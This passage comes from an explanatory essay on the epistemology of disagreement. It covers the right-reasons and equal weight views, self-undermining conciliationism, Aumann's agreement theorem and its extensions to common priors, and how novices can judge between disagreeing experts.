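But Nora's credence that she herself is a good judge should also fall to 0.36. Enoch needs her to lose more trust in Sam than in herself, and this calculation gives her no reason to. The difference has to come from her taking it as given that the share is $43. Enoch is right that everyone starts from her own beliefs, but Nora also believes that she is wrong as often as Sam when they disagree, and she can start from that belief too.

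### Mistakes about what is rational

Michael Titelbaum defends the stricter position that Kelly gave up. On the right-reasons view, whoever responded correctly to the original evidence should keep her credence, however many peers disagree. His argument begins with a ban on akrasia, which here means having an attitude while believing it irrational to have it. Suppose Vera's situation requires a credence of 0.2, but Hugh could make it rational for her to believe that 0.2 is irrational. A fully rational Vera would then have a credence of 0.2 and also believe that she shouldn't. The ban excludes that combination, so Titelbaum concludes that the false belief could not have been rational. On his view, a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality, even if Vera had what looked like good evidence for it.

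A defender of equal weight can accept the ban and still disagree about Vera. The defender may say that once Vera has met Hugh, her situation requires a credence of 0.5, and that she can have that credence and rightly believe it is rational. But on the equal-weight view, Vera should also become unsure whether the original evidence supported 0.2, and the right-reasons view does not allow this either. As Weintraub describes it, the right-reasons view permits nothing short of certainty about claims that one can know by reasoning alone. If claims about what evidence supports are of this kind, Hugh's dissent can't make it rational for Vera to doubt them.

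This is a very high standard. It would let the mathematician keep her full confidence even if the entire profession told her that the proof was unsound. Hugh should have responded correctly to begin with, but the view does not tell him what to do now, when he does not realize he made a mistake.

One can also question the ban. Weintraub recounts an example of Christensen's in which a philosopher who accepts equal weight disagrees with someone far abler than herself. The abler philosopher thinks it is irrational to let other people influence one's beliefs, because doing so betrays one's intellectual autonomy. They also disagree about a separate question, and she moves a long way towards the abler philosopher's view on both. She then suspects that her credence on the separate question is irrational, because she reached it by giving way, but she has no reason to think it inaccurate. If that combination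 can be rational, Titelbaum's starting point has exceptions. Weintraub grants such cases for the sake of argument but denies that they help when both parties accept that one should give way and disagree only about how far, since both are then aiming only at accuracy.

### Does equal weight lead to scepticism?

A more practical worry is that the equal weight view would leave people with almost no opinions on politics, religion or philosophy. In *How Skeptical Is the Equal Weight View?*, Carey and Matheson reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

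1. On every controversial question, a person knows of some peer or superior who disagrees with her and whom she has no independent reason to discount.
2. If the equal weight view is right, she should move at least halfway towards that person.
3. Moving that far would leave her without a belief on the question.
4. So if the view is right, she should have no beliefs on controversial questions.

The third step fails when two opinions are close. People with credences of 0.9 and 0.8 meet at 0.85, and both still believe the claim. Carey and Matheson see a more serious fault in the first step, because it treats each dissenter as if no one else had an opinion. If a peer denies that 1 + 1 = 2, everyone else's agreement is an independent reason to think he is wrong. Similarly, Graham Priest is a leading logician who believes that some contradictions are true. Most people who hear of him know less about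 logic than he does, but they also know that most other logicians reject his view.

Some writers compare the right way to weigh opinions in a disagreement to an election in which better-placed people have more votes. Such elections are rarely exact ties, so a person will usually have reason to favour one side. If that side isn't her own, she has to adopt the opinion she used to reject.

Scepticism returns because people seldom know which side a count of opinions would favour, so they can't use the count to dismiss the other side. Most don't know which view of free will has more followers, and a survey of living philosophers would not settle it, since dead philosophers who knew the same arguments should be counted too. It is also unclear how many votes to give a neuroscientist or a philosophy undergraduate, or how far to discount two philosophers who agree but had the same doctoral adviser.

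Even when we know which view most experts hold, their majority may be weak evidence for it. Carey and Matheson imagine that the majority view on free will had kept changing over the years while the arguments stayed the same. Today's majority would then be weak evidence of what the arguments support, because it could easily have gone the other way. Carey and Matheson don't think this is true of every public controversy. Some people believe that childhood vaccines cause autism, but there is no sign that experts could easily have reached that conclusion from the same evidence.

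Kelly once raised the much broader worry that if actual dissent matters, possible dissent should too, and a possible peer could deny almost anything. Carey and Matheson answer that only actual dissent is evidence that someone has made a mistake. Nora always knew that Sam might get a different answer, but she learned something new when he did.

So the equal weight view does require a good deal of scepticism, though this depends on how opinion divides and how much one knows about the division. That may not count against the view. People on every side of religious and political disputes are confident, and since they contradict one another, many of them must be wrong. A rule that made them less sure would be uncomfortable, but it could well make their beliefs more accurate. They could still vote or join a church, just as the doctor Laksha can choose a treatment without being sure it is the better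 one.

### Disagreement about disagreement

The equal weight view is itself controversial. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, uses this controversy to object to conciliationism, the family of views on which one should lose confidence or suspend judgment when peers disagree. The equal weight view is the most demanding of the well-known views in this family.

1. If people recognise that their peers disagree with them about a claim, they should suspend judgment about it.
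2. Philosophers recognise that their peers disagree with them about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend judgment about conciliationism.

The second step requires only that there be acknowledged peers on both sides of the debate, and there are many. It doesn't require a majority against the view. Dixon accepts that the conclusion does not make conciliationism false. It means that conciliationists are not permitted to believe their view by their own standard. The problem also applies beyond the equal weight view, because even Kelly's total evidence view requires its holders to give critics some weight. Weintraub counts only two positions as wholly immune: the right-reasons view and the extreme view that disagreement never matters.

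Another objection is that the equal weight view gives contradictory advice. Suppose Nora accepts the view, and a peer disagrees with her both about it and about some other claim. Under the view, she should meet the peer halfway on the other claim. But she should also become less sure of the view itself, and therefore give some weight to a rival rule under which she should move less on that claim.

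In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that any view telling people to give way on every subject undermines itself, since it tells them to give way to those who reject it. His solution is to give way on other subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. To show that this exception is not arbitrary, he imagines a magazine that rates consumer products, including consumer magazines, and always ranks itself first. When a reader complains of favouritism, the editors reply that they can't consistently recommend a toaster while rating a magazine that advises against it as the better guide. Elga thinks any basic method for forming beliefs must likewise favour itself over its rivals.

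Weintraub is not persuaded that the equal weight view can be an exception to its own rule. A magazine can rank itself first only if it comes out best in its usual tests, and a view on which people should yield to peers fails its own test when many peers reject it. Equal weight is also not basic in the way that the elementary rules of logic may be, because its supporters argue for it at length. She also agrees with Christensen that the exception goes against the reason for holding the view. People should give way because they make mistakes, and they make mistakes about disagreement as much as about anything else.

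Her own answer is that a believer in equal weight should give way on the view first, and only then apply what is left of it to other disputes. A driver who suspects her brakes should check them before she sets off. This removes the contradiction, because the view and its rivals no longer issue instructions at the same time. To find where the believer should end up, Weintraub uses a method of Matt Weiner's. Suppose she begins certain of equal weight, and meets a peer who is certain that one should never move at all. Let *c* be her credence in equal weight afterwards. If equal weight is right, she should be at the midpoint between 1 and 0. If her opponent is right, she should have stayed at 1. Weighting the two answers by how likely she now thinks each view is gives

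*c* = *c* × ½ + (1 − *c*) × 1

and so *c* = 2/3. She is less sure of equal weight than before but still thinks it more likely than not. If she began at 0.8, which Weintraub finds more sensible for any philosophical view, she ends at 0.57.

The adjustment also reduces the scepticism. Suppose this second believer has a credence of 0.8 in another claim, to which the same opponent gives a credence of 0. Plain averaging would lower her credence to 0.4. Since she now has only 0.57 confidence in equal weight, she should lower her credence in the claim to no less than about 0.57.

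Some critics say that the believer can't stop after one compromise, because she still disagrees with her opponent and must compromise again, until she has given up the view entirely. Weintraub replies that the opponent's opinion is not new information the second time. That seems right. A greater limitation is that Weintraub's example has only one opponent. By the same method, a believer who starts out certain and faces two such opponents ends at 0.6, and as the number of opponents grows, her credence approaches 0.5. If she starts at 0.8, it approaches 0.44. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume simple averaging and leave out anyone who agrees with her, but they suggest that the method avoids contradiction more reliably than it preserves belief.

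Dixon argues that conciliationism almost certainly cannot be defended and that its supporters should abandon it. Every defence rests on premises, and philosophers who are peers will almost certainly dispute some of them, so conciliationists must suspend judgment about those premises. One of his examples is the dispute over Elga's exemption. He applies the same argument to attempts to live with the problem. Will Fleisher has suggested that philosophers can endorse conciliationism without believing it, just as scientists can pursue a promising theory that they think is probably false. Other philosophers dispute that this is the right attitude, so by Dixon's argument conciliationists may not rely on it.

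Justin answers that Dixon's argument works only if any disagreement at all requires people to suspend judgment. With credences, it matters how many people disagree and how strongly. If eight peers have a credence of 0.9 in some defence of the view and two have 0.1, the average is 0.74, and a conciliationist can still rely on the defence to a fair degree. This is enough to refute Dixon's premise as he states it. But the example is hypothetical, and Justin himself says that the view has received "largely negative attention". On present evidence, a consistent supporter of equal weight should probably have only a middling credence in it.

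Nora's doubts about the general theory make less difference in the restaurant case than one might expect. They would affect how confident she should be in $43 only if rival theories implied that she should keep her confidence, and most of them don't.

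## Why ideal reasoners with the same starting point cannot agree to disagree

Philosophers mostly ask how much someone like Nora should change her credence once she learns that a peer disagrees with her. Economists and mathematicians asked instead where two perfect reasoners would end up if each kept responding to the other's opinion. They found that both would reach the same credence. The two need not be peers or have the same evidence, but they must have the same starting point.

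### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved the central result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Suppose two people would have the same credence in every claim if they had the same information. They then learn different things, and each updates by Bayes' rule. If their new credences in some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then those credences must be equal.

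The exact version starts from a list of possible states of the world, one of which is true. An event is a set of states.

- A *common prior* is a single assignment of probabilities to the states, from which both people start.
- A person's *information partition* divides the states into groups, or cells. She knows which cell the true state is in, but can't tell the states within that cell apart.
- An event is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

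Partitions also give a way to check whether an event is common knowledge. From the true state, you can move to any other state in the same cell of either person's partition, and repeat this as often as you like. The event is common knowledge if it includes every state you can reach.

Aumann's theorem is that if two people have a common prior, and their credences *q*₁ and *q*₂ in an event are common knowledge, then *q*₁ = *q*₂.

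The reachable states make up a whole number of the first person's cells, and in each of those cells her credence is *q*₁. The event takes up a share *q*₁ of the prior probability in each of those cells, so it takes up the same share of the reachable states overall. The reachable states also make up a whole number of the second person's cells, so by the same reasoning the share is *q*₂. Both numbers are the same share, so they are equal. Similarly, if 30 per cent of the pupils in every class of a school wear glasses, then 30 per cent of the school does, and regrouping the pupils into different classes doesn't change the school's percentage.

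### An exchange of bare numbers

Common knowledge is a demanding condition, but people can reach it by talking. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate a result they proved in 1982. Two people who share a prior over a finite number of possible states take turns announcing their credences. After each announcement, the hearer discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Eventually their credences stop changing, and by then they are equal.

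Their example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event is that the true state is 3 or 4. Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Announcement | What it rules out for any listener | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
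| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 again | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | nothing more | 1 to 3 |

Bob changes his estimate because Alice announces 1/3 again. If the true state had been 4, she would have begun with {4,5,6} and would also have opened with 1/3. Bob's 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, making her certain that the state was 4. Since she isn't certain, Bob can rule out 4.

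The example also shows why ordinary knowledge isn't enough for the theorem. Before anyone speaks, Alice already knows that Bob's credence is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 in all three of the states she considers possible. Bob likewise knows that hers is 1/3, yet they still disagree. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his credence, because for all he knows the state is 4, in which case she couldn't rule out 5 or 6, where his credence would be 0.

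Bob adopts Alice's number rather than the average, 5/12, and Alice keeps hers because she already knows everything he knows and more. No other formula for combining 1/3 and 1/2 would work in general, because if the true state were 4, the conversation would open with the same two numbers but end with both people certain that the event had occurred. An ideal listener instead uses the speaker's number to work out what the speaker might have seen.

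The two can agree without having used all their evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review of the 1982 paper, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each has a credence of 1/6 that the dice match. They therefore agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging credences, although telling each other their rolls would settle the question.

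Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite exchange of probability estimates could come from two perfect reasoners, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, each person says 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. So a transcript of two people refusing to change their estimates doesn't by itself show that either is irrational.

### How much they need to say

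The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that these conversations might be absurdly long, which would explain why real people don't reach agreement. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved otherwise. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

1/(δε²)

announcements. To come within 0.1 of each other with 90 per cent probability, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000. This limit is the same however much they know.

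An ideal reasoner can't predict which way her own credence will move next, so it follows a random walk between 0 and 1. While the two reasoners are still likely to be more than ε apart, each announcement tends to move the hearer's credence by about ε. A random walk with steps of that size reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps, so a disagreement that large is unlikely to last much longer than that.

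Aaronson also shows that the reasoners needn't announce exact credences. Each can just say whether their credence is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an outsider who shares their prior and has heard the conversation so far. The number of messages grows in the same way, although the limit he proves is 3,072 times as high, a factor he did not try to reduce.

The content of the messages matters more. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that if people exchange only their opinions about which action is best, which is closer to how a committee argues, they may need to communicate an arbitrarily large amount. Aaronson's limit also depends on the shared prior, because the 90 per cent is the two people's own probability that they will agree. If their prior is badly wrong, they may take far longer. He found a way for reasoners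 with limited computing power to imitate the conversation, but he concedes that the calculations would still be impractical.

### Are lasting disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, use these results to argue that most real disagreement is dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they hold others to, so someone can be dishonest in this sense while sincerely believing everything she says.

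1. Truth-seekers with a common prior don't knowingly disagree, even if they fall somewhat short of being perfect reasoners.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, so they either have different priors or aren't seeking the truth.
3. The difference in priors that best explains ordinary disputes is that each person assumes, without much evidence, that she reasons better than others.
4. People criticise this assumption when they see it in others, for instance in a manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified engineers.
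5. So most disagreements are dishonest, and self-deception usually hides this from the people involved.

For the second step they rely partly on how predictable people are. In an example of Aaronson's, Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob has just said 5 per cent. Once Alice has told Bob her figure, she should expect his next one to be 90 per cent on average. In practice she would expect him to go up only a little, if at all. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that stubbornness in a single conversation could be rational, but two ideal reasoners with a common prior could not expect each other to be stubborn time after time.

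The third step is weaker. Cowen and Hanson cite surveys in which 94 per cent of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. This is good evidence of vanity, but it doesn't show that vanity causes disputes about taxes or free will. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, offer a different explanation, supported by an experiment. They find that when people have to form a single opinion from information about two different things, their opinions can move apart, and stay apart even when everyone knows about the disagreement.

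Cowen and Hanson also note that academics who accept the theory go on disagreeing, and infer that most people don't fundamentally want the truth. But someone can understand the theorem and reject one of its assumptions. Aaronson, for example, thinks it is a mistake to assume a common prior.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare honest truth-seekers must be. If one person in ten thousand were one, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have discovered that they no longer disagree in this dishonest way. They know of no such pairs, apart from some that look like cults or fandom. This is weak evidence, since people probably wouldn't notice a thousand pairs among two billion people. It is stronger evidence against a higher figure, because the same formula would give ten million pairs if one person in a hundred were an honest truth-seeker.

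### Must rational people share a prior?

The usual argument for common priors comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other do disagree. He thought this might count against Harsanyi's view, but added that such people may also suspect each other of systematic bias.

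At the other extreme, some subjective Bayesians hold that no prior is more rational than any other, a view called permissivism about starting points. Cowen and Hanson answer that evidence rarely settles a question completely, so if any prior is acceptable, then almost any belief is too. Many people take a middle position, that each person should keep one prior for life but different people may be born with different priors. Cowen and Hanson reply that human DNA holds far too little information to encode an opinion on every topic people argue about. It could encode a general tendency to trust oneself, but that would be the same vanity they criticize.

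*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) gives a more original argument, based on where people's priors came from. Suppose two astronomers, Irene and Omar, have the same data, but Irene's prior leads her to a credence of 0.7 that the universe is infinite and Omar's leads him to 0.3. Hanson imagines Irene before she had any prior, wondering which one nature would give her, and calls her probabilities at that point a *pre-prior*. He requires that her pre-prior, conditional on nature assigning particular priors to her and Omar, match the prior she receives.

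So if Irene supposes that she received the first prior and Omar the second, her credence that the universe is infinite must be 0.7. If she supposes the reverse, it must be 0.3. She therefore has to think that an infinite universe is more likely if she, rather than Omar, received the prior that favours it. If she thinks that swapping the priors would make no difference to this likelihood, the two figures must be equal, and she and Omar can't disagree. Irene could avoid this conclusion only by believing that her prior had a special origin that made it track the size of the universe. Genetic inheritance doesn't give a prior that kind of origin. In Hanson's example, a woman who inherits a gene for optimism did not get it because optimism was more appropriate for her than for her sister.

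Irene can reject Hanson's requirement by arguing that the size of the universe has nothing to do with her genes. Even supposing that she had been born with Omar's prior, she can still put the chance that the universe is infinite at 0.7 and conclude that she would have been less accurate. Hanson would ask why she trusts a prior that she got by luck. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would want to drop the belief.

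The flea example is persuasive, but it concerns a single belief, which you could correct using everything else you know about fleas. Irene can't correct her whole prior this way, because she would need another prior to do it with. Hanson's argument therefore seems stronger against particular quirks, such as inherited optimism, than as a reason for everyone to share a complete starting point. Hanson defends the argument again in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, where he presents common priors as the obvious and easy way to avoid believing that one's own prior had a special origin.

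Aaronson objects that nothing could determine what the common prior is. It can't come from human genes, because an alien reasoning about the same possibilities should presumably share it. Mathematics doesn't seem to supply one either. If simpler possibilities get a higher probability, with simplicity measured by the length of a computer program, the probabilities depend on the choice of programming language. He argues that Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt that prior, though he doesn't conclude that every prior is rational.

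People with different priors will not always come to agree, even after seeing a great deal of the same evidence. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* shows that if they are also unsure how to interpret the evidence, two people can see the same infinite series of signals and still disagree.

It can be hard to tell whether people could have started from the same prior. For two people, one test is whether their probabilities would match if they pooled their information. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) shows that every pair in a group can pass this test even when no single prior fits everyone. In its example, three people try to identify a metal. The first thinks iron is more likely than platinum, the second that bismuth is more likely than iron, and the third that platinum is more likely than bismuth. Each pair has only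 one metal in common, so no two people conflict, but no shared prior can fit all three rankings because together they form a cycle.

This can't happen if there is at least one possibility that everyone in the group takes seriously. The truth is such a possibility as long as nobody has ruled it out. In the example, there is no metal that all three people take seriously, so at least one of them must have made a mistake.

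### Doubts and mistakes

Real people are never completely sure that others are sincere or have understood them, so they never quite have common knowledge. But if they share a prior, small doubts allow only small disagreements. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in which everyone is at least *p* sure of something, at least *p* sure that everyone else is, and so on. If two people with a common prior have common *p*-belief about each other's credences, those credences can differ by at most 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.95 the gap is at most 0.05, but with *p* at 0.6 it could be as large as 0.4. Colleagues who trust each other should therefore end up with similar credences, but political opponents who suspect each other of lying need not.

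The theorem also assumes that each person can interpret the other's numbers. Bob could rule out state 4 only because he knew exactly what Alice would have said in that state. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the case for common priors supports only the claim that rational people use the same prior. It doesn't show that they know what that prior is, or know that they share it.

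Perfect updating is the theorem's least realistic assumption. The theorem doesn't cover the kind of mistake that Nora and Sam make, because two ideal reasoners looking at the same bill would immediately get the same answer. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considers people who want to be perfect reasoners with a common prior but don't have the computing power. He proves that if they accept certain simple checks on their estimates, they can knowingly disagree about something only if they also disagree about how large someone's errors are on average.

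Private information about the world has no bearing on that average, so Hanson infers that such disputes are really about who makes more mistakes, not about information. This brings back the question of who counts as a peer, which Nora and Sam already agree on but political opponents like Ann and Beth do not.

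## What an expert is and how an outsider can recognise one

Nora and Sam can judge each other's arithmetic because they have split bills for years. The wedding planner who has heard two forecasters disagree about Saturday's weather has no such history with them and can't read their charts. She has to decide whether they are experts and, if so, which is more likely to be right.

### Definitions of an expert

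Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about her field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms, because someone who has merely avoided a few popular errors may still know little. Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. The expert must also have the skill to find true answers to new questions.

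A reputed expert is someone many people believe is an expert, whether or not she is one. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert" that covers people who know a field's evidence and debates thoroughly but are largely wrong about its main questions. If two specialists contradict each other on most of those questions, at least one of them can be an expert only in this weaker sense.

It is hard to say exactly how an expert's beliefs must compare with other people's. Grundmann points out in *Experts*, a survey of the debate, that an expert may have more false beliefs than an uninterested layperson, simply because she has so many more beliefs. In his view, the best truth-based definition of an expert is someone who can reliably form many beliefs about the field, and who does so better than most people of her time and well enough by an absolute standard. By this test Ptolemy was an expert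 astronomer in his day, although schoolchildren now know things he didn't, but Franz Gall, who read people's characters from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert.

Grundmann still rejects the definition because of cases like Max's. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who instantly answers any question he sends. Max can give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is not a mathematician. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, would exclude him because an expert must be able to form judgments without relying entirely on someone else's word, as a coffee connoisseur must be able to taste the coffee. She also requires deep understanding, which Grundmann thinks is too demanding. He cites the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. On Grundmann's own definition,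 an expert has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is competent enough as a result.

Other philosophers define experts by the help they can give. On one account, an expert is someone who can help laypeople by passing on true beliefs. On another, which Michel Croce has defended, she is someone who can help her discipline make progress. Grundmann gives counterexamples to both. The first account leaves out experts who can't teach. The second leaves out a scientist who can no longer speak or write after a stroke, and so can't contribute to her subject, but who may still think clearly about it. It also wrongly includes mathematicians who have helped biology advance without being experts in biology.

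For someone who only wants the right answer, it hardly matters whether Max counts as an expert, since his answers are as good as Andrew's. But because Max's answers come from Andrew, anyone who has already heard from Andrew learns nothing more by asking Max.

### A novice and two rivals

Goldman calls the wedding planner's difficulty the novice/two-expert problem. A novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them. She therefore can't do what scientists do with one another, which is to test a colleague's judgment against their own. The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as "blind". Goldman replies that a novice who doesn't know an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that they are better than her rival's. He lists five places to look:

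- the arguments that the two experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and professional posts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes through the same list and argues that a novice would need expertise to use any item on it well enough to settle a serious dispute. He compares the attempt to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert judges questions in a field where she lacks competence.

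The arguments seem the least useful of the five. A novice can't check most of an expert's premises, or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that the novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one forecaster answers everything her rival says, while the rival leaves her points unanswered, that is some sign she knows more. He puts much less weight on speed and polish, since a coached witness can have both. Grundmann and Levy are more sceptical, because quacks and lobbyists can prepare answers too, and a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

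Grundmann describes a German television debate from January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides from traffic do harm at levels near the legal limit. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler argued that if they did, smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann cited study after study and came across as awkward. Both men were professors, and the debate left viewers confused, though Köhler seemed slightly more convincing. But only Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field shared his view. Viewers could have learned this from a quick search online.

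### Do numbers count?

That search would have helped only viewers who already knew whose agreement mattered. A novice can't start by counting the experts on each side, because she must first know who the experts are. Grundmann proposes that she start with membership of the scientific community. When science works properly, it admits trained people, stays open to different views and rewards rigorous criticism, so its members are probably competent. She can then adopt the view most of them share. If she learns that the system has broken down, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko, she should stop relying on it.

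Even a correct count can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet the thousandth gives a novice no more reason to believe him than the first. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. For a guru and one follower,

ratio for both opinions = ratio for the guru's opinion × (chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true ÷ chance that the follower agrees if it is false)

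Suppose the guru is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. His opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises a novice's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. A blind follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the novice's credence stays at 0.8. The same is true of a follower who copies the guru only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Agreement from an equally reliable adviser who worked independently would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the novice's credence to 0.94.

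Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions are not worthless in general. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that examples such as the guru are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey has raised a related objection, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad looked the answer over first, or chose Beth because he had reason to think she was good at logic, his agreement seems to add some support for it. A guru's followers may likewise have chosen him with some care.

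Barnett accepts the point about checking but defends a version of Goldman's principle. On his account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose Beth is right 80 per cent of the time, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes and leaves her right answers alone. He is then twice as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, and his agreement raises an outsider's credence in her answer from 0.8 to 0.89. If Chad only checked that Beth was generally reliable, the outsider's extra evidence is his good opinion of her, which would count just as much if he had missed the exam.

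Opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anybody. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions are therefore bound to agree with one another, so their opinions count as only one. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an outsider should think the two equally likely.

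Goldman's conclusion follows whenever the second person would have been just as likely to agree with the first if the claim had been false. Coady is right that one person's influence on the other doesn't by itself make this so. A novice needs to know how likely the others would have been to dissent if the first expert had made a mistake.

Sometimes many people agree on the basis of very little evidence, even if everyone is sensible. Coady discusses what economists call information cascades. Suppose people give their verdicts in turn, and each has a private hint that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own hint favours no, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A thousand people may then say yes on the strength of two hints, which together support a credence of only about 0.69.

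Coady nevertheless defends, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts. Goldman allows that a novice may often presume some independence among scientists, since they criticise one another's work. But if opinion is more evenly split, he thinks the smaller group may deserve more trust. He wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered them, because he believes creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

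Scientists have to rely on one another, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Levy doubts that a novice can tell this sensible reliance from herding, because doing so takes knowledge of the field. People who reject climate science exploit the difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. Levy's objection is strong when experts are closely divided but weaker when they are almost unanimous, because many opinions that are only slightly independent can together be strong evidence. If each of a hundred further opinions had a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, even after allowing for all the earlier ones, together they would multiply the odds by almost 14,000. The main danger is then a single error that would have misled all the experts.

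### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accept the basic claims that the examiners consider fundamental, so a degree in a thoroughly mistaken field is evidence that its holder has learned the field's mistakes. Credentials also reflect past performance, which may not continue. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. How well status predicts accuracy is an empirical question, but in lasting disputes status often doesn't distinguish the sides. Levy notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of people who set out to cast doubt on inconvenient science.

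Fileva still thinks that training, professional posts and awards are a layperson's best guide to who is an expert, even though they miss some people who are self-taught. But she warns that experts' authority is limited to their field. The epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020 were experts on the spread of infection, but whether a lockdown was a good idea overall also depended on the economic and psychological harm it would do, and on how to weigh that harm against the lives it would save. Even if every epidemiologist had agreed, part of the advice would have been outside their field.

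Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough to justify some caution about a study funded by the manufacturer, though bias may not explain all of it, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

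A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to detect, because the colleagues who might confirm an expert's claim share it. Each side in a dispute can also accuse the other of bias. Levy thinks most climate scientists face less direct financial pressure than industry-funded sceptics, but he points out that many scientists depend on grants and all can gain from prestige. A novice can see that both sides have interests but may be unable to tell which interests distort more.

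### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. To use them, she has to know which of an expert's past answers were right. Goldman's solution is that she may be unable to assess a claim now but easily check it later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person today can only guess whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it does. Someone who sees an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true can infer that the astronomer has knowledge and methods she lacks, without following the calculations.

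A novice can test repairs and cures in the same way. She may not know how to fix an air conditioner, but she can tell whether it works afterwards. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine. Goldman adds that a few proven experts can give her reason to trust many more, because they train other people and can vouch for them.

The wedding planner can check forecasters' predictions every day, but a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Grundmann notes that historians, mathematicians and philosophers make few predictions that outsiders can check, and that many scientific predictions are tested only in laboratories, with results that laypeople can't interpret. Even a practical success may not show what a novice needs to know. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic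 can fit them, but not that the car needed them.

Experts sometimes can't agree on what happened, even afterwards. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Yet other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. He suspects track records are least available when people most need them, because a clear record would probably have settled the dispute already.

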